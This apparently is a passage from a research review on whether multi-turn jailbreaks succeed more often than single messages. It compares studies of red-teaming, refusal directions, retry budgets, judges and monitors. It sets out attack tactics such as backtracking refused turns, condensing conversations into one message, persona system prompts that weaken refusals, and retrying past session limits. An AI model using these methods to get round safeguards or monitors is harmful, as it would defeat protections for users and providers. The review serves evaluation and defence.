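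Jordan also cites evidence that agreement with earlier requests carries over to later ones. Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested seven persuasion techniques in 126,000 conversations and found that, on average, they raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The most effective was a version of the foot-in-the-door technique.

Asking for too much did not significantly increase any model's compliance when Jordan repeated the experiment with more serious requests, taken from public benchmarks, that six of the models sometimes refused. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. These refusals concerned usable material such as instructions or code, whereas the 60 mild requests asked only for an opinion.

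### Measurements inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in space. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in this space linked to refusal and found that suppressing it stopped models from refusing. Researchers can now measure how far along this direction a conversation puts the model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues took this measurement for Llama-3-8B during their attack. At the final layer, the reading was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about -0.01 by the third. They describe this as a steady drift away from refusal, but about 94 per cent of the fall happened in the first turn, when the attack also reworded the request and gave the model a role. Most of the change may therefore be due to the new framing rather than to accumulated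 conversation.

Framing alone can have large effects. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the text of each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using five prompts that gave the model different personalities. They tested seven open models with three existing attacks. In one case, on Llama-2-7B, changing the prompt raised the success rate from 2 to 58 per cent, and in another, on Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the rate from 54 to 2 per cent. The position of the model's activations along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether an attack would succeed.

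For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than no personality prompt. This count favors finding an effect because it takes the best of five attempts. The effects also followed no simple pattern. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate by 56 points and another's by 4, and left the third unchanged. Without attack text, harmful requests failed under every personality. Park and colleagues changed the system prompt, not the earlier turns, and their models are several generations old.

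A short harmless exchange seems to do much less. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a detector that checks for a refusal signal inside the model. It responded to 93.0 per cent of harmful requests sent on their own, and to 89.5 per cent when they followed a harmless question and answer on a related topic. Like Jordan's result, this suggests that one ordinary exchange does not disable a model's refusals, though it does not show what fifty would do.

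A model's refusal can also weaken even when the model still detects the harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary conversation with settings where models could use external tools. With tools, the models' internal states still held substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but that information led to refusal less robustly. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. The experiment concerned tools, but it shows how context could weaken a refusal even if the model still largely recognizes the harm.

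A model could refuse a request despite a low reading along a single direction, because there are different kinds of refusal. The request may be objectionable, beyond the model's abilities or missing details. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different directions produce these kinds of refusal. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, steering the model with a direction built from requests beyond its abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50, even though the prompts were harmful.

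### Long conversations without an attacker

If safety training covers mostly short exchanges, safeguards should also weaken for people who talk to a chatbot for weeks without trying to bypass them. The evidence is mostly legal and journalistic. Salmani and Lewis cite a lawsuit over an adolescent who formed a months-long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and later died by suicide. The suit alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect suicidal discussions and sometimes reinforced them. They also mention a man who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot called Eliza.

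Salmani and Lewis note that such accounts do not establish causation. The accounts also don't show that the length of the conversation caused the bad replies, since a chatbot could have handled the same message just as badly on the first day. Salmani and Lewis also cite Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that gave dieting advice, but it followed fixed rules and was not a generative model, so the explanations above don't apply to it.

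A proper test would put the same sensitive request early in some ordinary conversations and late in others, then compare the replies. Salmani and Lewis's long conversations don't test this, because the simulated user pressed for something harmful from the start. Jordan came closer by opening with a harmless question, which made all nine models more cautious, but the harmless part was only that one question.

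## Do several turns succeed more often than one?

Earlier turns can help or hinder an attacker, and only measurement can show which happens more often. Several research teams have reported a low success rate for single messages and a higher one for conversations. In most of these comparisons, though, something besides the number of turns also differed, such as the attacker, the harmful goals or the number of tries.

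### Human attackers against automated ones

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, examined whether people could break four defences that had done well in published tests. They gave experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) a chat window and 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. The red-teamers could not see inside the model, edit its earlier replies or write the start of its next one. Each had 30 minutes per goal and could send any number of messages in that time.

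A second red-teamer started from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then judged every jailbreak the human reviewers had approved. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks. The table shows the share of goals reached.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
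|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

CYGNET is a closed system, and its automated figures come from the paper that introduced it.

The headline claim is that human attackers succeed more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that report single-digit rates for automated attacks. LAT and CYGNET roughly fit that description. RR does not, because people reached only about half the goals, and DERTA does not, because at least one automated attack reached two-thirds of them. A low automated rate also does not guarantee a low human one, since CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks in the table but worse against people.

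How much of the gap comes from the extra turns is less clear. Of the successful attacks on HarmBench goals, 91.62 per cent took more than one turn, but the red-teamers had no turn limit, and some of these attacks might have succeeded in a single message. Li, Han and colleagues suggest testing this by limiting red-teamers to one turn. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) reports that condensing such conversations into one message can make them more successful.

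People also differ from programs in ways unrelated to the number of turns. The red-teamers could invent a new approach for each goal and choose among three settings for how random the model's replies were. Some of the programs, however, had the advantage of being able to use the model's internal values. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, and add that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated red-teaming.

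A successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Expertise mattered more on a separate set of 43 biosecurity questions, which the researchers put to a model after "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The red-teamers had no background in the subject and, even without the 30-minute limit, succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defences. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

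The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). The dataset includes no failed attempts, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate a success rate. Other researchers have replayed its prompts to test newer models.

### Single messages and conversations on 15 closed models

The Scale AI study used variants of one small model, Llama-3-8B. The Cisco study by Conley and Chang, published in May 2026, compared single messages with conversations on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 per model. An attack here is one attempt within a conversation, and the success rate is the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's objective.

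The table gives nine of the models, in order of their multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
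| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other four Claude models had single-turn rates of at most 3.64 per cent and multi-turn rates between 12.97 and 16.20 per cent. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18 and 12.61 per cent, about half that of the full GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, some of which are in Jordan's experiment.

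Comparisons down a column are fairly solid because, according to Cisco, every model faced the same prompts in the same testing software. In the clearest comparison, turning on reasoning, which lets Grok 4.1 Fast work through a problem before it answers, cut its multi-turn rate by 44.83 points. The attacker's choice of strategy made much less difference on average. Across all 15 models, step-by-step escalation succeeded in 20.04 per cent of attacks and role-play in 29.89 per cent, but within any one strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 points apart.

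Comparisons across a row are much weaker because Conley and Chang do not say that the two tests used the same harmful goals, and they sort the results by different lists of subjects. The single-turn list includes hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn list includes murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a system prompt. In the multi-turn test, success ranged from 3.70 per cent of 54 attacks for bomb threats to 61.33 per cent of 75 attacks for murder. These samples are small, but if the real differences are anywhere near that large, the choice of goals could greatly change a model's average.

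The two tests must have differed in their goals, methods of attack or way of counting, because the success rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was 34 points lower with several turns than with one. On the same goals, extra turns should not make a capable attacker less successful, since the attacker can always open with the message that would have worked alone. If differences between the tests could lower the rate for Nova Lite that much, they could also account for some of the 22-point rise for GPT-5.4.

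A difference in overall difficulty between the two tests can't explain all of the results, because the success rate rose for some models and fell for others. Each test evidently exposes weaknesses that the other doesn't. This supports the study's more careful claim, that a low single-turn success rate is a poor guide to how a model will hold up in conversation. It does not establish that conversation made GPT-5.4 nine times as easy to jailbreak, although Cisco's own summary and the press featured the ninefold rise.

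The exact percentages are uncertain for two more reasons. First, the success labels came with the test data, and Conley and Chang did not recheck them or describe how much of the labelling people did. Second, they calculate margins of error as if every attack were independent. This gives GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate a margin of about four points either way, but nearly five attacks on average shared each conversation, so the true margin is probably wider.

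Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells a security product, AI Defense, and in its blog post about the study it argues that protection has to move outside the model and then names the product. The study tested models without a finished product's filters, so it could not measure how much such protection would help. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it, which is plausible but not a finding of this study.

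An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. The highest multi-turn success rate was 92.78 per cent, on Mistral Large-2. Developers publish few comparable figures. Conley and Chang note that Anthropic's public Risk Reports concentrate on catastrophic capabilities and do not give separate attack success rates for single-turn and multi-turn tests. Cisco says it knows of no public benchmark or developer's report that shows a difference between settings as large as the one on Grok.

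### More turns also mean more attempts

A sceptic can accept all the multi-turn figures and still doubt that conversation is what makes the attacks work. Each turn gives the model another chance to slip, so the earlier sum for ten tries per goal applies here too. With $n$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

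If $p$ is 5 per cent, ten attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. With five attempts that chance is 23 per cent, and with twenty it is 64 per cent. This increase doesn't depend on context from earlier turns, since the attacker could make each attempt in a new session.

The formula can also be turned round to ask how many independent attempts would produce a given multi-turn rate:

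$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

For GPT-5.4, with $p$ at 2.74 per cent and $P$ at 24.68 per cent, the answer is about ten tries. For Claude Opus 4.5 it is about five and for Gemini 3 Pro about seven. Roughly ten tries or fewer could therefore account for the largest-sounding increases in the Cisco study, if the goals matched and each attack gave the attacker that many chances.

Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because some goals are much harder than others. In *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations from several datasets against five models and recorded how many succeeded within one, five and ten trials. Their results can be used to check how far the formula overshoots. The table shows three cases with a success rate near 5 per cent after one trial, and the last column gives the rate that independence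 would predict.

| Dataset and target | One trial | Five trials | Ten trials | Ten trials, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.8% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 39% |
| CoSafe on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.9% | 11.1% | 13.4% | 46% |
| RedQueen on Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 21.2% | 33.6% | 52% |

MHJ is the Scale AI dataset, and CoSafe and RedQueen are two other collections of multi-turn prompts. The judge was GPT-4o-mini for MHJ and Llama Guard for the other two.

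Repetition alone multiplied the success rate by between two and five. The resulting rates were always well below those given by the sceptic's formula, and on CoSafe the second five trials added barely two percentage points. The formula therefore gives an upper limit in practice, but the measured effect of retrying is still as large as many of the reported differences between one turn and several.

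The strongest evidence on the other side is an experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, in which escalation raised the success rate far more than repetition did. However, their attacker repeated the request within one conversation, where the earlier refusals may have lowered the success rate. Repeating it in ten fresh sessions would have been a stronger baseline.

A test that allows retries in conversation but only one attempt with a single message will make conversation look more dangerous than it is. Chang would presumably answer that this doesn't matter. She told Help Net Security that real adversaries do not stop at the first refusal, and that a company that deploys a model has to worry about everything they might do next. She is right about the danger, but an attacker who sends single messages can keep trying too.

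### How budgets and judges change the result

Studies of multi-turn attacks have allowed very different numbers of tries. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues used their MT-JailBench framework to run five published attacks on the same 159 goals. At first, each attack used the settings from its original paper and its own judge, with a limit of 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

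In a separate check, they kept the large budget but counted a success only if three judges agreed. They then combined the small budget with the three-judge requirement. The table shows the share of goals reached on GPT-5.

| Attack | Original settings | Small budget | Three judges | Small budget and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
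| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the original settings, but Crescendo did better when both were tested under the same conditions. Crescendo also came first on the three other targets, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama-3, although it is the oldest and one of the simplest of the five attacks.

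The attacks' success rates fell for different reasons. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget, which fits their design, since both can abandon a failing approach and try another. FITD's success rate barely depended on the extra exchanges but fell 59 points under the stricter judging. When Zhang and colleagues scored FITD's replies with each judge separately, the judge designed for FITD counted more than twice as many successes as the judge from Chain of Attack. They suspect that a judge written for one attack can inflate that attack's results.

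The last column counts a success only when the judges are unanimous, so one judge's mistake can exclude a real success. That column may therefore be too low, and the first is probably too high, which makes the ranking more informative than the percentages.

All five attacks use several turns, so the experiment cannot show whether several turns succeed more often than one. It does show how much a success rate can change when the target, the goals and the basic method stay the same. Chain of Attack's success rate dropped by almost 70 points, more than any gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates in the Cisco study.

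#### Which parts of an attack matter

Zhang and colleagues also replaced Crescendo's components, one at a time, with their counterparts from other attacks. Changing how the attacker writes each message had the largest effect. Changing the rules for rewording a failed message, or for deciding when to continue or start again, had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, write each message after reading the conversation so far, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. The researchers think this may partly explain why those two are stronger, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

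They then combined the best components into a single attack, which did better than both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 models. On Llama 4 Scout, for instance, it achieved 89.94 per cent of the goals, compared with 64.78 per cent for Crescendo and 59.75 per cent for X-Teaming. Crescendo did better than the combined attack on the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Another of their experiments partly supports the sceptic. One version of the attack worked through a prepared list of different strategies, while the other used the same strategy every time and relied on random variation in its messages. After 15 runs, the two had achieved similar numbers of goals. Trying again can apparently achieve much of what elaborate planning does, at least when the messages are good to begin with.

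Four models appear in both this study and Cisco's, so readers can see how much the choice of attack affects a model's apparent safety.

| Model | Cisco's multi-turn attacks | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% | 21.38% | 0.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% | 30.82% | 3.14% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.47% | 49.69% | 62.26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | 62.89% | 40.25% |

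The columns are not directly comparable, because Conley and Chang count attacks while Zhang and colleagues count goals. But the two Claude models are well below Grok and Gemini in every column. The order of Grok and Gemini reverses under X-Teaming. Testing Claude Haiku 4.5 with X-Teaming alone would suggest that multi-turn attacks almost never work on it, but Crescendo reached more than a fifth of the same goals.

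### The same goals in one message and in several

MultiBreak contains 10,389 conversations for 2,665 harmful goals. Each has two to six messages, all fixed in advance, so the attacker does not adapt to the replies. Song and colleagues compared these conversations with single-message attacks generated by an existing tool for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

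Matching the goals removes one of the main doubts about the Cisco study, but the way the conversations were selected is still a problem. Song and colleagues generated candidates, ran them against several models, and mostly kept those that succeeded in at least 75 per cent of the combinations of model and judge. They mention no such filter for the single messages, so the comparison may favour the conversations.

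They also ran a smaller test that largely avoids this problem. They chose 50 goals from a different dataset, had their trained attack generators write new conversations for those goals, and compared the conversations with the dataset's original single-message prompts.

| Target model | One message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
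| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations still did better on all three models, but by 3 to 13 points rather than up to 44.8. On Llama, though, longer conversations did worse than shorter ones. The longer conversations also strayed further from the original goal, according to an automated measure of similarity in meaning, probably because the generators had trained mostly on shorter examples.

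These are small samples. With 50 single messages, a rate of 8 per cent means four successes, so two or three lucky replies would noticeably change the rate. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the generators were trained on thousands of successful attacks, while the single messages came straight from the dataset. A fairer comparison would have used a generator with the same training to write single messages.

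The choice of judge adds more uncertainty than the number of turns does. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard classified 83.3 per cent of the main MultiBreak conversations as successful at the first trial, and GPT-4o-mini classified 26.6 per cent. People who checked a sample of that model's replies agreed with Llama Guard 77.2 per cent of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 13.4 per cent. Llama Guard was still unreliable, flagging 60 per cent of the replies that people considered harmless.

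On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the GPT judge agreed with people more often than Llama Guard did, 88.6 per cent of the time against 77.9 per cent. A judge that is accurate on one target model can therefore be misleading on another. The MHJ row in the earlier table of repeated trials is also weaker evidence as a result, because it relied on the GPT judge's verdicts on the DeepSeek model.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

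To test whether conversation itself helps, a researcher would need to give the same attacker the same goals under two conditions. The attacker would get ten replies from the model in each, either within a single conversation or across ten separate sessions of one message each. In both conditions, the attacker could use each reply to write the next message. The attacker would then learn at the same rate in both, and only the model's context would differ.

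Every reply has to count towards the ten, including any that the attacker removes by backtracking. Otherwise, an attacker who discards refusals gets extra attempts. The researcher also should not select conversations because they worked before, unless the single messages were selected the same way.

The judge should see everything the attacker obtained for a goal, across all ten replies, because an attacker can collect an answer in pieces under either condition. A judge that reads only the last reply will miss some of these successes. If it reads a long and increasingly hostile conversation, the tone may sway its verdict, so it would be better to give it the model's replies without any sign of which condition they came from. People would then have to check a sample of its verdicts for each target model.

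The system around the model must also stay the same. A provider's monitor might stop a single blunt message but let a gradual conversation through, and a session-level monitor might do the reverse. Either result would look like an effect of the number of turns. Running the experiment once on the bare model and once on the finished product would separate the monitor's effect from that of the number of turns.

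None of the studies above tested an attacker who gets ten fresh sessions and learns from each. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may not need that test. It could do as Scale AI did and let skilled people attack the chatbot for half an hour using any method. The results would show how exposed the chatbot is, but not whether limiting conversation length would make it safer.

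## Does having to take turns hinder the attacker?

Having to take turns could hinder a jailbreak, because each turn is another chance for the model to refuse. It could also help, because the attacker can use each reply to plan the next message. Which effect is larger depends mainly on what happens after a refusal.

### Why turns might get in the way

An attack spread over eight turns has to get past the model and any turn-level monitor eight times, while a single-message attack has to do so only once. The model can refuse at any turn, and the monitor can flag any message or reply.

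The attacker also has no control over what the model writes back. Suppose the customer who wants 40 per cent off a coffee machine has prepared all her messages in advance. She asks what a generous apology for a late delivery would look like, expecting the assistant to suggest a large discount, but it suggests a free bag of beans. Her next message asks for a sample note making that offer, so the assistant writes a note offering beans. Her plan has failed even though the assistant hasn't refused anything. Because each reply is sampled at random, the same messages might have worked an hour earlier.

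Conversation takes time as well. Scale AI's red-teamers needed about 15 minutes per successful attack. A program is faster and doesn't tire, but the model must reprocess the whole conversation at every turn, so later messages take more computation than earlier ones. Providers can hinder attackers further by limiting how many messages a user may send in an hour, how long a conversation may run, or how many refusals an account may receive.

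### Why turns might help

An attacker who isn't tied to a script can respond to what the model writes. When the assistant offers beans, the customer can ask what the shop does for people who already have plenty of coffee. If the assistant refuses, she may be able to tell from its wording which part of her request caused the refusal.

An attacker who works over several turns keeps her earlier progress after a refusal. She has to fix only her latest step, while someone who put everything into one message has to make the whole message work on the next try.

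In the comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, attackers that read the chat system's replies did better than attackers that followed a fixed plan, but the two kinds of attacker also differed in other ways.

### What does a refusal cost?

Suppose an attack needs eight steps, and the model or a monitor stops each step with probability 0.1. If a single stop ends the attempt for good, the share of attempts that survive is

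$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

or 43 per cent. Turn-taking has then defeated more than half of the attacks, even though each step was very likely to get through.

Now suppose a stop costs only a retry. Each step takes $1/0.9$ messages on average, so the expected total is

$$\frac{8}{0.9} \approx 8.9$$

or about nine messages. The same model with the same tendency to refuse now costs the attacker roughly one extra message.

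Real products fall between these two cases. The table also includes some intermediate cases and a stricter model that stops each step with probability 0.3.

| What happens after a stop | Each step stopped 10% of the time | Each step stopped 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The first stop ends the attack | 43% succeed | 6% succeed |
| The second stop ends the attack | 77% succeed | 20% succeed |
| The third stop ends the attack | 93% succeed | 38% succeed |
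| The attacker goes back to step one | About 13 messages on average | About 55 messages on average |
| The attacker retries the same step | About 9 messages on average | About 11 messages on average |

In the second row, an attack succeeds if it meets no stop, which happens 43 per cent of the time, or exactly one. That one stop can come at any of the eight steps, which adds $8 \times 0.1 \times 0.43$, or about 34 per cent. In the last two rows, every attack succeeds eventually, so only the number of messages matters. If $s$ is the probability of a stop, the expected number when every stop sends the attacker back to the beginning is

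$$\frac{(1-s)^{-8} - 1}{s}$$

A provider that lets users continue after two refusals loses most of its protection against the attacker in the left-hand column. Making the model stricter helps little if attackers can retry without penalty, since tripling the chance of a stop adds only about two messages to the attack. If the first stop ends the attack, the same change cuts the success rate from 43 to 6 per cent.

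A limit on conversation length has a similar effect, because a stopped message uses up a turn. If the conversation closes after eight messages, the attacker succeeds only if none are stopped, which happens 43 per cent of the time. A limit of ten allows for two stopped messages and raises the success rate to 93 per cent. A limit therefore has to be very low to matter, and ordinary users would reach it too. The attacker could also start new conversations, and at 43 per cent each would need 2.3 on average to succeed.

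Experiments usually place the attacker near the bottom of the table. Even the smaller budget that Zhang and colleagues imposed allowed up to three retries per turn. The reported success rates could therefore overestimate how often attacks would work on a product that suspends accounts after a few refusals, though the attacker might have more than one account.

#### Backtracking

If a refusal stays in the conversation, a retry is usually less likely to succeed, as the experiments with edited histories showed. An attacker can avoid this by removing the refused turn, which is called backtracking.

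Backtracking is possible because the model is stateless. After a refusal at turn $t$, the history would normally grow to $H_t$, which includes the refused message and the refusal. A caller who supplies the history can instead resend $H_{t-1}$ with a different message, so the model receives a conversation that contains neither. Users can do much the same in a chat window that lets them edit an earlier message and continue from there.

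An attacker who removes a refusal from the model's context still remembers it. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that automated attackers did better when they kept a record of the turns they had removed.

The provider may still have the refused request in its logs, since the request reached its servers before the attacker removed it from the conversation. A monitor that checks only the submitted history would find no sign of the refusal, but one that also keeps removed turns would have a record of repeated attempts. Backtracking therefore moves the attacker to the bottom row of the table only if the refusal has no consequences outside the context.

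#### Why the steps aren't independent

The calculation assumes that the chance of a stop is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what happened before, but both assumptions are probably wrong. Early questions in a gradual attack are often harmless, so most of the risk of being stopped comes in the last few. A refusal that stays in the conversation history makes another refusal more likely, while a helpful answer can make one less likely. An attacker who learns from replies may also get better with each attempt.

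Some goals are harder than others, and this alone can change how many attacks survive. Suppose an attack takes eight steps and the first stop is final. If every goal has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a stop at each step, 43 per cent of attacks survive. If half the goals never trigger a stop and the other half trigger one 20 per cent of the time, the average chance is still 10 per cent, but 58 per cent survive. A model may also refuse some steps every time, in which case retrying will not help.

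*TAF-MED* (2026) illustrates how far real conversations can depart from the assumption that replies are independent. It covers people who say they intend to treat themselves medically, not jailbreaks, but it records the safety of three successive replies in each of 4,000 conversations. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4 per cent at the first turn, 63.0 per cent at the second and 53.1 per cent at the third. If replies had been independent, about 87 per cent of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply. The actual figure was 71.6 per cent, so unsafe replies were concentrated in some conversations.

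Differences between models explain part of the clustering. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, the share that later became unsafe ranged from 24.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no single value for the chance of a stop would describe both models.

### Is live exchange needed at all?

If an attack depends on the exchange itself, it should fail when the attacker puts all the messages into one. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *M2S*, the peer-reviewed version of *One-Shot is Enough*, using the 537 conversations in MHJ, Scale AI's dataset of successful human jailbreaks. They replayed the conversations against four models, then used three fixed rules to condense the user's side of each conversation into a single message and sent those messages to the same models. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a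 score of at least 0.25 as a success.

| Target model | Original conversation | Single message, from the least to the most successful rule | Best of the three rules for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The headline claim is that single messages did better than the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure is from the last column, where the single messages had three attempts and the conversation had one. Used alone, the rules had effects ranging from a 7.8-point fall in the success rate to a 14.3-point rise. Of the 12 combinations of model and rule, six did better than the conversation and six did worse.

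*One-Shot is Enough* repeats the test on two other collections of multi-turn attacks. Of the 24 combinations, 16 did better than the conversation, six did worse and two did equally well. The attacks evidently didn't need a live exchange to work, but the evidence that they work better without one is mixed.

In ten of the 12 combinations on MHJ, however, the conversations produced more replies with the maximum harmfulness score than the single messages did. On GPT-4o mini, the share was 31.7 per cent for the conversations and between 15.6 and 22.9 per cent for the single messages, depending on the rule. This is difficult to reconcile with the paper's statement that condensing an attack significantly raises the severity of the violations.

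The single messages were also easier for a monitor to catch. The classifier Llama Guard 3 passed 66.1 per cent of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6 to 58.5 per cent of the single messages made with any one rule. The single messages had a higher pass rate, 71.0 per cent, only when the researchers again counted the best of three.

Two features of the test disadvantaged the conversations. The red-teamers had written their messages in response to other models, so a replayed message might not fit the new model's last reply. The judge also scored only the final reply of each conversation, while the reply to a single message could cover the whole sequence.

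However, every attack in MHJ had already succeeded in a live conversation. People found those 537 successes by spending many hours trying approaches, reading replies and adjusting, and the rules only reformatted the results. The study therefore shows that an attacker can deliver a known attack without live exchange, but not that the attacker could have found it that way.

*One-Shot is Enough* suggests that a few tactics, such as building on an earlier refusal, depend on the back-and-forth, but its numbers are too small to support this. In the 18 cases where that tactic appeared, the harmfulness score fell from high to zero in the single-message version once, rose from zero to high twice, and stayed high ten times.

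An attacker may also be able to find an attack without seeing the target's replies. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for conversations that a trained attacker planned in full without them. Reading the replies probably still helps, as the comparisons by Li and Zhang and their colleagues suggest.

These results weaken both cases. If a script works without the model's replies, feedback from those replies can't be what makes it succeed, and their unpredictability can't be much of an obstacle either. A product that makes users take turns also doesn't stop them from putting the whole attack into the first message.

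### Does a delay between turns matter?

A delay can affect a model's reply only if the software adds the time to the context and the model uses it.

*Before You Continue* (2026) tested whether models do this when someone's safety depends on it. In one scenario, a patient has an appointment for a tooth extraction under sedation and must stop drinking two hours before arriving. After the cutoff has passed, the patient asks whether it is better to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. A safe assistant would say not to drink it, but one model, Kimi K3, recommended steady sips.

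The researchers built 3,418 test inputs of this kind, most of them with a timestamp on every message, and gave them to 13 models. When asked directly how much time had passed or remained, the models answered correctly 92.4 per cent of the time. When the user instead asked for help with something that broke the rule, the models caught only 30.5 per cent of the violations. The rate ranged from 0.1 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 84.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the only model above 50 per cent. Opus 5 also gave the most false alarms, at about 7 per cent.

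When the system prompt stated how much time had passed, the models did better, but they still missed 37.4 per cent of violations in a separate set of 33 scenarios. Without timestamps, they asked for the missing information in only 3.7 per cent of the cases where they should have. *Before You Continue* notes that most common chatbots don't add timestamps to messages, so the main results may understate the problem.

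*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports a related weakness in 18 models. When deciding whether to use a tool again or rely on its earlier result, the models often failed to account for the time that had passed between messages. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) explains that this test kept the earlier timestamps fixed and varied the gap before the next question. It also describes other tests, including one in which deadlines expire during a break in the conversation. None of these tests involves a jailbreak.

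No published experiment appears to have varied only the delay between the typed turns of a jailbreak. A researcher could easily design one that sends the same messages with gaps of a few seconds, an hour or a day, once with timestamps and once without. Without timestamps, any difference in the results would have to come from the software around the model.

The research on elapsed time supports the guess that a model which overlooks a missed medical deadline probably won't become suspicious when a user types unusually fast or comes back after a long break. If so, a delay would mostly affect people, giving the provider's staff more time to review a flagged account and the attacker more time to think.

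#### Timeouts and message limits

The effect of a session timeout on an attack also largely has to be inferred. Google's 15-minute limit on audio-only sessions falls within the range of average times that Scale AI's red-teamers needed, so a limit like it might cut off many attacks by people. But those red-teamers were typing, and speaking may be faster or slower. A program could finish an eight-turn attack well within the limit. If the software can restore the history after a timeout, the attacker loses only a few moments.

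*SAGE* (2025), a framework for safety testing, compares conversations limited to five, six and seven turns. Its "defect rate", which measures safety failures, rose from 5.7 to 6.7 to 7.9 per cent as the limit increased. Only the difference between five and seven turns was statistically significant. On these figures, cutting the limit from seven turns to five would prevent about a quarter of the failures.

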